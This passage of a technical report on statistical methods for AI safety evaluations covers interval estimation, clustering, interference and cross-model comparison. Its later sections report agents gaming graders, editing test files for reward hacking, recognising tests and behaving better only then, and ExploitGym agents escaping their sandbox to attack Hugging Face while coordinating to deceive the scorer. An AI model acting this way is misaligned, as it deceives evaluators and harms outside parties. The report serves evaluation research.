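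The average effect therefore lies between (0 − 17)/200 and (6 − 4)/200, or −8.5 to +1.0 points. This interval is valid for every possible pool of 200 prompts. Ding cites more refined exact intervals, which researchers construct by testing a series of hypotheses with Fisher's method and keeping the effects the tests don't reject.

| Method | 95% interval in the example | Target |
|---|---|---|
| HC2 or HC3, with 1.96 or t | −7.9 to −0.1 | Either |
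| Bayesian, uniform priors | −9.1 to +0.2 | Wider population |
| Newcombe's hybrid score | −9.8 to +0.4 | Wider population |
| Exact counts | −8.5 to +1.0 | Fixed pool |

Only the robust interval excludes zero. The exact interval has guaranteed coverage and is just 22% longer. For graded scores, guaranteeing coverage lengthens the interval much more. With 200 prompts, Freidling's simplest interval, which uses only the limits of the scale, would extend about 19 points on either side of the estimate.

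### The case for an explicit model

Researchers at two government institutes propose instead to model how the scores arise. They argue that evaluators already make assumptions when they average scores and apply a standard formula, so it is better to state a model and use all the structure in the data.

NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple one for the comparison of two variants is

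log[p_i/(1 − p_i)] = α + βZ + b_i

where p_i is the chance that prompt i gets a score of 1, Z is 1 for the intervention variant and 0 for the baseline, and b_i is the prompt's own tendency to succeed or fail. The model assumes that the b_i follow a normal distribution. It can then use every model's answers to a question to learn how difficult the question is.

Keller and colleagues used mixed models to analyse the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For accuracy on a wider population of questions, well-specified mixed models gave estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals.

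The estimated difficulties were also useful on their own. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models struggled most with chemistry, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the models' results. In a safety evaluation, such estimates could help identify prompts with a broken grader, or a kind of request that gets past every version of a model.

Rare failures are still a problem for a mixed model fitted without a prior. If the intervention group has no failures, the fit keeps improving as β moves towards minus infinity, so β has no finite estimate. Arawjo notes that Keller and colleagues themselves see limited use for any non-Bayesian method on very small benchmarks.

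### HiBayES and partial pooling

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) adds priors. It is a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for hierarchical Bayesian models, designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Such evaluations are becoming more common because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

The main idea is partial pooling. Test items belong to subdomains, which belong to domains, and the model assumes that rates within a level are similar. When a category has little data, the model also uses data from the other categories, which moves the category's estimate towards their average and makes it more stable. The evaluator can analyse many categories in one model.

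Luettgau and colleagues also choose a distribution to fit the data. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, they ran each model about ten times per task. On most tasks, the models passed every time or failed every time. A binomial model with one shared success rate fits this pattern badly, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate.

Some of the evidence for HiBayES is weaker than it looks because it compares intervals with different coverage. Luettgau and colleagues call conventional standard errors too narrow because they are narrower than the model's 95% intervals, but a range of one standard error on either side of the estimate covers only about 68% of a normal curve. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 47% on 1,257 coding items, the conventional 95% interval is 44% to 50%, almost the same as the model's 44% to 49%. With that much data, the hierarchical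 model barely changes the margin of error for a single domain.

Their rule that two models are equivalent when one model's interval lies inside the other's is also risky for safety claims. Under a uniform prior, a model with 5 failures in 10 prompts has an interval from 23% to 77%, which contains the interval for a model with 40 failures in 100. The rule would call these models equivalent, even though ten prompts are far too few to tell.

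### Priors when failures are rare

The usual objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that evaluators state their priors openly, so others can criticise those priors, and usually know something about how a model will perform. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking, before fitting, that the priors imply sensible results.

That check is essential for rare failures. In their examples, the prior for overall performance is normal on the log-odds scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This puts 95% of the weight on rates between 12% and 88%, which is reasonable for a capability benchmark, but a failure rate of 1% is 4.6 standard deviations from the mean.

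If an evaluator used this prior separately for each variant in the rare-failure example, the most probable log-odds would correspond to failure rates of about 6.6% for the baseline and 3.4% for the intervention, compared with observed rates of 4% and 0%. A prior based on the failure rates of earlier models could do better, but the result would then depend on how similar the new model is to them.

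Partial pooling has a related drawback. Suppose a model complies with 3 of 12 requests about biological weapons and almost none in the other categories. Pooling would pull the high rate down towards the others. That is correct if the 3 failures were bad luck, but it hides the most important finding if the model has a weakness specific to biological weapons.

### The design-based reply

Freedman's objection to regression applies to these models too. Random assignment justifies comparing two group means, but it doesn't imply that prompt difficulties are normally distributed, that effects are additive on the log-odds scale, or that categories resemble one another. In Neyman's framework the pool of prompts is fixed, and a red team could have filled it with 190 prompts that never work and 10 that always do.

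NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages, but notes that they offer some ways to check those assumptions. With thousands of scores from 22 models, such checks can be informative. With four failures in 200 prompts, evaluators depend more on the assumptions but are less able to check them, because many different statistical models fit the data equally well.

For a single comparison with yes/no scores, the exact interval handles small samples without a model. A model is much easier to justify when an evaluator wants an estimate for each of a dozen categories with ten prompts apiece, because exact intervals would be too wide to use.

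### A coverage test on real prompts

Researchers could compare the methods directly with prompt-level results from a large safety benchmark. They would need several thousand prompts, failure rates between about 0.5% and 5%, and both variants' scores on each prompt, from which they could calculate the true average effect.

For the fixed-pool target, researchers would choose 200 prompts, redraw the assignment 10,000 times, and count how often each method's interval contained the true effect for those prompts. For the wider target, they would also redraw the 200 prompts each time. With 10,000 repetitions, they could estimate this coverage rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The benchmark should include some prompts that the intervention makes worse and some categories with unusually high failure rates, to test partial pooling where it is most likely to fail.

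Arawjo comes closest to this, with simulations that draw small random subsets from real benchmark results and from synthetic data. But the simulations concern same-prompt comparisons, and Arawjo says the intervals in the accompanying software still need validation for split designs.

Other studies of hierarchical models measure stability and accuracy. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that HiBayES estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than bootstrap estimates. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, report that their Bayesian model reduced mean absolute error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts. Both results are encouraging, but a strong prior can make an estimate stable and more accurate on average while its interval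 still misses the truth too often. If a hierarchical model kept its nominal coverage at low failure rates and gave shorter intervals than exact counting, evaluators would have a good reason to use it even though randomisation does not justify its assumptions.

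## Clustered assignment and prompts that affect one another

Red teams often write prompts in groups. They might put ten requests inside the same role-play story, and if the story gets a model to comply with one request, it is likely to work for the others. A group of prompts that share a source, template, environment or assignment is a cluster. Clusters can make a pool of 400 prompts no more informative than a much smaller one, but only if the prompts are assigned or chosen in certain ways.

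### When to cluster

The rule in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) is to cluster at the level at which the researcher assigned the treatment or sampled the units. If the researcher sampled units individually and assigned treatment to each one separately, there is no reason to cluster, however similar the outcomes within a group are.

Unnecessary clustering can make an interval far too wide. Abadie and colleagues therefore reject clustering just because outcomes within a group are correlated, or just because it makes the standard error larger. Many researchers cluster in these cases because they think extra caution does no harm.

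When the evaluator assigns each prompt in the fixed pool separately, correlation between prompts is not by itself a reason to cluster the standard errors, because Neyman's variance does not depend on which prompts resemble one another.

### Forty template families of ten prompts

Suppose the running example's 400 prompts come from 40 templates with ten prompts each, and that the baseline outcomes, the intervention outcomes and the effects each have a correlation of 0.5 within a template. If the evaluator assigns each prompt separately, the true standard error is still 3.35 points, and the HC2 estimate is still typically 4.11.

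Now suppose the evaluator assigns whole families, with 20 going to each variant. The estimate then depends on the family means. The mean of m prompts, each with variance S² and with correlation ρ between any two, has variance

[mS² + m(m − 1)ρS²]/m² = (S²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, it is 5.5, so Neyman's variance is about 5.5 times larger and the true standard error rises to about 7.9 points. The 400 prompts are then about as informative as 73 separately assigned ones.

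HC2 misses this and still gives about 4.1 points, so a nominal 95% interval would cover the true effect in only about 70% of assignments. A cluster-robust standard error corrects the problem by adding up the residuals in each family before squaring them:

V̂ = (1/n₁²) Σ_f (Σ_{i in f} ê_i)² + (1/n₀²) Σ_f (Σ_{i in f} ê_i)²

The first sum runs over the families f on the intervention variant and the second over those on the baseline. HC0 squares each residual separately, so it omits the products of different residuals from the same family, which reflect the correlation within that family.

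The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for the average effect on these 40 families and for the average effect over a large population of templates from which the 40 are a random sample.

| Unit of assignment | Target | True | HC2 | Clustered by family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | These 40 families | 3.3 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Whole family | These 40 families | 7.9 | 4.1 | 9.6 |
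| Single prompt | Population of templates | 6.5 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Whole family | Population of templates | 9.6 | 4.1 | 9.6 |

The HC2 standard error is large enough only in the first row. Clustering nearly doubles the standard error in that row because it adds variation in the average effect between families. That variation is irrelevant if these families are the only ones of interest.

In one intermediate case, where the 40 templates were a random half of a library of 80 and the evaluator assigned each prompt separately, the true standard error for the whole library would be about 5.2 points.

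Abadie and colleagues point out that it takes information from outside the data to know whether the evaluator sampled the templates from a larger set. But anyone can check the data for clustered assignment by looking at whether prompts in the same family tended to get the same variant.

### A test on census data

Abadie and colleagues tested the rule with an artificial population built from the census records of 2.6 million Americans, using states as the clusters. In one simulation, everyone had the same chance of treatment but the effect differed widely between states. Robust 95% intervals covered the true effect 95% of the time, while clustered standard errors were on average 29 times too large. In another, the effect was the same everywhere but the chance of treatment varied between states. The robust intervals then covered the true effect 31% of the time, and the clustered intervals 91%.

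They also propose two new variance estimators for cases where the chance of treatment varies between clusters but each cluster has both treated and untreated units. In the simulation closest to the census data, coverage was 47% for robust intervals, 100% for clustered ones, and 97% and 95% for the new ones. The new estimators need many treated and untreated units in every cluster, so families of ten prompts are probably too small. The estimators offer no improvement when the evaluator assigns whole families.

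### Clustering by question group

Miller recommends clustered standard errors whenever an evaluation's questions were drawn in related groups. In a same-prompt design, the evaluator adds up the differences D_i within each group before squaring:

SE = (1/N) √{Σ_f [Σ_{i in f} (D_i − D̄)]²}

With the 40 families, this raises the standard error from 2.39 to about 5.6 points, and the interval becomes −26 to −4.

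Miller found that accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error of a single model's score by 3.05 on the DROP benchmark, which asks several questions about each passage of text. If every passage had the same number of questions, the DROP result would imply a correlation of a little over 0.5 within passages. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The increase may be smaller for a difference between two variants, because a passage's difficulty cancels out if it is equally hard for both.

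This advice agrees with the sampling half of Abadie and colleagues' rule. On MGSM, for example, it makes sense to cluster by problem, not language, because the problems represent other similar problems, while the languages are a chosen list. The advice and the rule differ when the pool contains every group of interest. A developer who checks a patch against all 40 templates known to break a model has not sampled templates, so clustering by template would overstate the uncertainty about them.

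### METR's trial of AI tools

Becker and colleagues faced this choice in METR's 2025 trial. Its 246 tasks came from only 16 developers, and tasks by the same developer form a natural cluster, since some developers work faster or get more out of AI. But the trial randomised access to AI separately for each task.

The main analysis is a regression of the logarithm of completion time:

log T_i = α + β AI_i + δ log F_i + e_i

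Here AI_i is 1 if the developer could use AI, and F_i is the developer's forecast, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take without AI. The quantity e^β − 1 expresses the result as a percentage change. The unadjusted average time was 34% longer with AI, partly because the tasks assigned to AI happened to have longer forecasts (an average of 116 minutes, compared with 106). The regression adjusts for the forecasts and estimates a 19% increase, with a 95% interval of +2% to +39%.

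By default, Becker and colleagues use HC3, the robust version that enlarges residuals the most. They cite the rule on clustering and argue that it does not necessarily call for clustering by developer, even if a developer's residuals are correlated, because they assigned tasks individually and did not recruit developers at random. They add that clustering is appropriate for anyone willing to treat the developers as a random sample, and report that clustering gives a similar interval.

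Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the public data and reproduced METR's published interval, +1.6% to +39.0% before rounding. Lijo obtained it by clustering standard errors by developer, although the paper names HC3 as its default. Lijo then used a jackknife that leaves out one developer at a time, with a multiplier from the t distribution, and got −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero.

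The jackknife interval is wider mainly because, with 16 developers, it uses a multiplier of 2.13 instead of 1.96. The standard errors implied by the two intervals are similar, at about 0.080 and 0.082 on the log scale.

A simulation in which the tool's effect varied between workers gives some support for the larger multiplier. Lijo found that with 16 workers and 15 tasks each, nominal 95% intervals had 88% coverage using a bootstrap over tasks, 91% using a bootstrap over workers and 95% using the jackknife. With 60 workers, coverage was 89%, 94% and 95%. Adding workers barely improved coverage for the bootstrap over tasks because that method doesn't account for variation between workers.

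The right method depends on which tasks and developers a claim covers. HC3 suits a claim about the 246 tasks in the trial, and the low coverage of the bootstrap over tasks is not evidence against using HC3 for that claim. The bootstrap over tasks suits, at most, claims about new tasks from the same 16 developers. The clustered and jackknife intervals are for claims about a wider population of similar developers, and the jackknife is safer with so few developers. Because METR did not recruit the developers at random, even the jackknife interval shows only the minimum uncertainty for that population.

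The estimated slowdown also depends on the type of average. The log regression compares typical times. Comparing total hours instead gives a slowdown of 24%, with a jackknife interval of 0.4% to 53.2%. Lijo attributes the difference between the two estimates mainly to completion times varying more with AI than without it.

### METR's change of design

The estimates from the follow-up trial had the opposite sign. METR reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for new recruits (−15% to +9%). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and some people declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

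No standard error can correct for this selection. Unfinished tasks were a smaller problem in the first trial, where developers did not finish 7 tasks assigned to the group without AI and 6 assigned to the group with it. Among developers who finished all their assigned tasks, the slowdown was 21%, close to the overall result.

In February 2026, METR said it was working on a new design. One option is to give developers fixed tasks, so that they can't choose which to submit. Another is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. METR might also randomise by developer, so that each person uses AI for every task or for none.

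Under that last option, the developer is the unit of assignment, so the analysis has to cluster by developer. METR expects this design to have less statistical power and to worsen selection among developers. The follow-up had about 14 tasks per developer, so even a correlation of 0.1 between a developer's tasks would multiply the variance by about 2.3.

In the follow-up, developers often worked on an unrelated task while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The time recorded for one task could therefore depend on what else the developer was doing, including whether AI was allowed on those other tasks.

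### Interference between prompts

The potential-outcome notation assumes there is no interference, meaning that one prompt's outcome does not depend on another prompt's variant. This assumption can fail if agents share a memory file, a code repository or a simulated office. If the two variants share a rate limit, extra model calls made by the intervention can cause baseline runs to time out. A grader that sees outputs in batches may judge a borderline answer more harshly when the answers around it are refusals.

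Suppose 400 agent tasks share a memory file. When the model complies with a harmful request, it saves its working steps there, and these help it to comply with other requests. The compliance rates might be:

| Share of tasks on the intervention | Baseline | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| Half | 35% | 20% |
| All | – | 15% |

A split design with 200 tasks per variant estimates, on average, that the intervention lowers compliance by 15 points, but switching every task from the baseline to the intervention would lower it by 25. The split design understates the benefit because baseline tasks leave harmful instructions in the memory that intervention tasks can use.

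The figure of −15 points is still a genuine average effect. Aronow and colleagues show how to define one without assuming that interference is absent. They replace Y_i(1) with prompt i's expected outcome when it gets the intervention, averaged over the possible assignments of the other prompts:

Ȳ_i(1) = E[Y_i(Z) | Z_i = 1]

Here Z is the full list of assignments. The expected outcome under the baseline has the same form, and the average difference between the two is well defined as long as the evaluator knows the assignment probabilities.

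But this average depends on the experimental design. A split into two groups of 200 never puts all 400 tasks on the intervention, so without further assumptions the average can't be used to estimate what would happen if the developer applied the intervention to all of them.

Park and Wager (2026) distinguish two effects in *Neyman Jackknife*. The average direct effect is the effect of changing one prompt's variant while the others are assigned at random, which is −15 points in the example. The global average effect compares every prompt on the intervention with every prompt on the baseline, which is −25 points. A developer deciding whether to deploy a safety intervention usually wants the global effect.

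To estimate it, the evaluator needs environments in which every task gets the same variant. Suppose the 400 tasks run in 40 separate environments of ten. If a coin flip assigns each task, the chance that all ten tasks in an environment get the intervention is 1 in 1,024, so the evaluator will probably see no such environment. The evaluator can instead assign 20 whole environments to each variant. This is clustered assignment, so the design effect applies if outcomes within an environment are correlated.

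### Variance estimation and the Neyman jackknife

Interference also undermines the usual standard errors, because a single assignment can change several outcomes. Harshaw and colleagues handle this with the same optimised bounds they use for complex assignment schemes, but the evaluator must first specify which assignments can affect each outcome.

Park and Wager propose a method that needs no variance formula for the particular estimator. The evaluator lists, for each outcome, the assignments that could affect it. The procedure then has four steps:

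1. Choose a group of assignments to leave out.
2. Also leave out every outcome that those assignments could affect, which Park and Wager call the "halo".
3. Recalculate the estimate from the remaining data and square its difference from the original estimate.
4. Repeat for other groups and add up the squares, multiplied by a constant that depends on the design.

If each assignment is an independent coin flip and the evaluator divides the assignments into K fixed groups, the constant is 1 and the estimator is

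V̂ = Σ_k (τ̂ − τ̂_(−k))²

where τ̂_(−k) is the estimate without group k and its halo.

The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of τ̂ by how much τ̂ would change on average if the assignments were redrawn one group at a time, with the rest kept fixed. The evaluator can't see the outcomes under the redrawn assignments, so the jackknife uses the recalculated estimate in place of the average of τ̂ over all the redraws. Using anything other than that average can only make the variance estimate larger on average, so the Neyman jackknife is conservative on average for any estimator and any number of prompts.

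Without interference, the leave-out variance estimator nearly reproduces the Neyman estimator. If the evaluator splits 400 prompts and leaves out one from each variant at a time, the result is the Neyman estimator multiplied by 400/398. If the evaluator instead assigns 40 isolated environments as whole units, it leaves out environments rather than prompts, and the factor becomes 40/38.

A wide halo makes the jackknife variance estimate more conservative. Suppose 400 tasks form a ring, each outcome depends on assignments up to two places away, and the evaluator leaves out one block of 20 assignments at a time. Each recalculation then drops 24 outcomes: the 20 in the block and a halo of two on each side. By Park and Wager's formula, the resulting variance estimate is about 36% larger than the one from Newey–West, a standard method for data in which neighbouring observations are related. In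 their simulations of two more complicated kinds of experiment, the jackknife's intervals were about as wide as those from existing methods.

The guarantee depends on a correct list of which assignments affect which tasks. If the evaluator leaves out a cache that several tasks share, the estimate may be too small. If all 400 tasks use one memory file, the halo of any assignment is the whole pool, so no tasks are left for recalculating the estimate.

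### Preventing interference

Evaluators control the software, so they can usually prevent interference more easily than they can model it. The most effective step is to run every prompt in a new session with an empty memory and a fresh copy of the environment. This matters even more in a same-prompt design, where the second variant could otherwise find the first one's answer.

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer checks financial briefs, running each review in its own session so that one review could not influence another. About 30% of the 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs (interval for the difference, 10 to 35 points). A program graded each brief against the company filings.

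Running the prompts in random order, with the two variants mixed, prevents outages and slow periods from affecting mainly one variant. The evaluator should fix the order in advance. In METR's first trial, developers could choose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. Becker and colleagues note that this could have biased the result if, for example, developers did the non-AI tasks first, while they had more energy. Random order does not stop shared memory from carrying information between tasks, so the tasks still need to be isolated. Each variant should also have its own rate-limit quota, and the evaluator should rerun timeouts instead of scoring them as refusals.

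Graders should see one output at a time, in random order, without knowing which variant produced it. Lijo similarly recommends a blind audit of the final work in both groups. If outputs must be graded in batches, the evaluator can mix the variants at random within each batch, but scores may still depend on which outputs appear together. Putting only one variant in each batch avoids mixing them but makes each batch a cluster.

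An evaluator who can't isolate the tasks can at least test for interference by varying the share of tasks on the intervention across environments. In the memory example, baseline compliance would be 37.5% in environments with a quarter of the tasks on the intervention and 32.5% in environments with three quarters. Without interference, the two rates would be the same on average. But detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power would take at least 2,800 baseline runs, so isolating the sessions usually takes less work.

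## Comparing different models on a shared benchmark

Running each prompt in a fresh session prevents interference, whether the evaluator compares one model with and without a filter or two models from different companies. Many published safety results compare models across companies. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

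The same-prompt arithmetic doesn't change, but treating two companies' models as two "variants" creates several problems. Some only make the standard error wrong, which a better formula can fix. Others bias the estimate, and adding more prompts or runs doesn't remove that bias.

### No random assignment

On a shared benchmark, every model answers every prompt, so there is no random assignment from which to calculate Neyman's margin of error. The lack of random assignment doesn't bias the estimated difference between models, but a confidence interval has to be based on variation in which prompts were chosen or in the responses each model generates.

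Neyman's variance would apply in full to two models from different companies if the evaluator flipped a coin for each of 400 prompts to decide which model answered it. A business that sends each customer's question at random to one of two models is running this kind of experiment.

An evaluator might also use a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' scores within each prompt and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. This resembles Fisher's test, but it relies on generation noise because nothing was randomly assigned. The test is still valid for the hypothesis that both models have the same chance of compliance on every prompt, because if that is true and the runs are independent, the two scores on a prompt were equally likely to have been swapped between the models. If outputs never vary, one prompt with two different scores is enough to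 disprove the hypothesis.

Pairing the scores matters more when the models are unrelated, because their failures may overlap very little. Suppose two models each comply with 120 of the 400 prompts. For new prompts of the same sort, the standard error of each model's own score is 2.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is 1.2 points if 108 of the 120 failures are on the same prompts, and 3.2 points if the failures are unrelated. A reader who sees only the scores and their error bars can't tell which figure applies. Wang points out more generally that one error bar per model isn't enough for every comparison in a list, since two similar models may both differ greatly from a third. Evaluators can solve this by publishing each model's score on every prompt.

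### Models as bundles of settings

A benchmark score depends on the model's weights, the system prompt, the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), the limit on output length and the date of the test. Zhou and colleagues planned to run 16 models at the same temperature with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. In practice, the Claude models returned their code through a forced tool call, o4-mini did not accept a temperature setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a limit of 16,384 tokens. The runs took place on different days over two weeks.

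The measured difference is unbiased for the bundles as the evaluator ran them. It can be badly biased for a reader who wants to know which company's training produced the safer model. Suppose model A is the running example's model, and the intervention is a safety instruction in the system prompt. Model B comes from another company and responds less to the same instruction:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
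|---|---|---|
| Model A complies | 30% | 15% |
| Model B complies | 24% | 20% |

B looks safer than A by 6 points when neither model gets the instruction, and A looks safer by 5 when both do. If the evaluator tests A with the instruction its developer recommends and B with no instruction, A looks safer by 9. All three differences are correct, but they compare the models under different conditions, so rerunning the benchmark many times would not make them agree.

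Epidemiologists encountered this problem long ago, because a treatment such as "losing weight" has many versions with different effects. The assumption that all versions lead to the same outcome is called treatment variation irrelevance. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) applies this literature to language models and lists three responses from Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán. Researchers can specify the treatment narrowly enough that its remaining versions have the same effect, vary the version and show that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average effect across versions is still meaningful.

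In a model comparison, a narrow specification means publishing every setting and limiting the claim to those settings. Varying the version means running both models under several system prompts and scaffolds and checking whether the ranking holds. The ranking in the table changes between the two columns. The averages over the columns are 22.5% for A and 22% for B, but they are useful only if real deployments use the instruction about half the time.

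Whether to test a model with or without its safeguards depends on the decision the comparison will inform. In September 2026, Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards the company applies in production. Those results describe the model itself, but customers who use the product with those safeguards may see fewer failures. Comparing the results with a rival's score would be unfair to Opus 5.5 if the rival was tested with its filters on.

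The wording of the task can matter as much as the software. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's model Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability", and Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out by itself, and Astra used the engine in none of 5 runs. With only five runs, the true rate could still be as high as 50%, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance. If two models interpret an ambiguous instruction differently, a benchmark will record one as cheating when the real difference is in how they read the instruction.

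### Prompts that one model's failures selected

Red teams often build a benchmark by trying prompts on a model and keeping those that work. With outputs that vary between runs, this biases the result even if nobody changes the model. Take the earlier pool in which the baseline's chance of compliance is 0.9 on 100 prompts, 0.3 on another 100 and zero on the rest. The red team runs each prompt once and keeps the ones that succeed:

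| Chance of compliance | Prompts screened | Prompts kept, on average | Compliant answers on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 9 |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 400 | 120 | 90 |

The model complied with all 120 of these prompts during screening. On a rerun, the unchanged model complies with only 75% of them. An evaluator who used the screening results as the "before" score would report a 25-point improvement from an intervention that does nothing. The drop is regression to the mean, since some prompts entered the pool only because the model happened to comply with them during screening.

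The intervention in the earlier example lowers the two nonzero chances to 0.5 and 0.1, so it would reduce compliance on the 120 prompts to 40%. The evaluator would report a fall of 60 points using the screening scores and 35 points using fresh baseline runs. Even the 35-point fall is larger than the 15-point effect on all 400 prompts.

Comparing two companies' models on such a pool is worse. Suppose a second model has the same distribution of compliance probabilities as the first, but its weaknesses are unrelated to the first model's. Both models have an average compliance rate of 30% on the 400 prompts, so they are equally safe. On the 120 prompts selected by the first model's failures, the first model complies with 75% and the second still complies with about 30%. The benchmark shows a 45-point gap between two equally safe models, with a same-prompt standard error of about 6 points. There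 would be no gap if the second model shared all of the first one's weaknesses. The bias is therefore hard to correct afterwards, because it depends on how alike the models are.

If the red team screens with both models and keeps every prompt that either one complies with once, it keeps about 204 prompts, and each model complies with about 49% of them on a rerun. Both rates are too high as estimates for the original pool, but the difference between them is zero, which is correct because the two models are equally safe.

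Selection can also arise when more effort goes into attacking some models than others. Anthropic warns in a post on its Alignment Science Blog that different failure rates across models may partly reflect a failure to find the setup that would make each model misbehave. Gray Swan collects attacks for its tests from public competitions, in which participants adapt their attacks to the models available. On a stored set of such attacks, a model released later could look safer because nobody has yet adapted an attack to it. A live competition lets attackers adapt to every model, but the models then face different prompts. Gray Swan's competition of November 2026 included 24 models, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

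### Contamination and test recognition

A benchmark is contaminated if a model had access to its prompts or solutions during training or testing. Suppose 80 of the 400 prompts were on a public list, and a developer trained a model to refuse them. If the model complies with 30% of the other 320, its measured compliance rate is 24%. This rate is correct for the fixed-pool target, since the model does comply with 24% of these prompts. For the wider-population target, it is 6 points too low, which is more than twice the running example's same-prompt standard error. The training also gives the model an advantage over a rival that never trained on the list.

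Agents can also find solutions while the test is running. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating, and people checked each successful case it reported. CAISI found several examples of agents finding solutions and gaming the grader. It had collected the logs for other purposes, and the models and numbers of runs could differ between benchmarks, so the examples don't show which models cheat most often. If one model finds solutions more often than another, the contamination doesn't cancel when the two are compared.

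*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026. OpenAI agents in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Scores from such runs are affected by interference as well as contamination.

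Private prompts make it harder to train on a benchmark, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model would comply with 30% of harmful requests from real users, but recognises the test in half its runs and always refuses in those runs. Its measured compliance rate would be 15%, the same as the intervention's rate in the running example, so we couldn't tell from the scores alone whether a model is safer or just better at recognising tests.

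Evaluators sometimes look for runs in which the model writes that it may be in an evaluation. Dropping those runs removes only part of the bias. If the model mentions the test in 20% of runs but recognises it silently in another 30%, the remaining runs show a compliance rate of about 19%, still well below the 30% rate without test recognition. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in some of its audits and chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention an evaluation, but it considers this selection far from sufficient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The bias affects a comparison whenever one model recognises tests more often than the other, or changes its behaviour more when it does.

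### Missing outcomes

Some runs end without a score because the request timed out, the provider's API gave an error, or the grader returned a refusal instead of a score. Suppose this happens to 20 of the 400 prompts under the intervention variant, and the model complies with 57 of the other 380. The compliance rate among scored runs is 15%, as before. But the rate over all 400 prompts would be 14.25% if the 20 unscored runs were all refusals, and 19.25% if they were all compliant.

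With a baseline rate of 30%, the effect is between −15.75 and −10.75 points. When 5% of the outcomes under one variant are missing, these worst-case bounds are always 5 points apart. That gap is larger than the standard error in the running example, which is 2.4 points in the same-prompt design and typically 4.1 in the split design. Adding the uncertainty from the choice of prompts gives a range from about −20 to −6. With 4,000 prompts, the standard error would fall to less than a point, but the bounds would stay 5 points apart.

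The worst case is often unrealistic, and an evaluator may be able to defend a narrower range. Retrying the failed runs is usually better. If 15 of the 20 finish on a second attempt, the bounds are only 1.25 points apart. Leaving out the missing runs and reporting 15% assumes they would have had the same compliance rate as the rest. This is doubtful if, for example, long and detailed answers to harmful requests are more likely to time out.

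Zhou and colleagues lost five answers from one model, all to the same problem, so they dropped that problem for all 16 models. This kept the comparison paired and changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 points, but it changed the target from 100 problems to 99. Doing the same in a safety evaluation would be riskier if the prompts that cause errors are also the most dangerous.

If a provider's filter blocks a prompt before the model sees it, the user gets no harmful answer. An evaluator comparing products should therefore score the block as a refusal, but one comparing the underlying models should treat it as missing.

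### Graders that make different errors on different models

Human and AI graders both make mistakes. Let p be a model's true compliance rate, a the share of compliant answers that the grader misses and b the share of refusals that it wrongly marks as compliant. The measured rate is then, on average,

m = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a and b are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 10% and b = 5%, an effect of −15 points becomes −12.75 points, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude.

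Grading errors that differ by model can create a difference where none exists. Suppose both models comply with 20% of the prompts, and the grader wrongly marks 2% of each model's refusals as compliant. It misses 10% of the first model's compliant answers but 40% of the second's, perhaps because the second model puts the harmful details deep in a long reply. The measured rates are 19.6% and 13.6%, a false gap of 6 percentage points.

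If the evaluator knows a and b for each model, solving the formula for p removes the bias:

p = (m − b)/(1 − a − b)

Both models then come out at 20%. To estimate a and b, people must check a random sample of each model's answers, including ones the grader marked as refusals. The uncertainty from that sample adds to the margin of error.

The evidence on AI graders is mixed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks without doing the intended task. Agents could easily cheat on its programming tasks by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into their code. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting the unambiguous cases when compared with human review.

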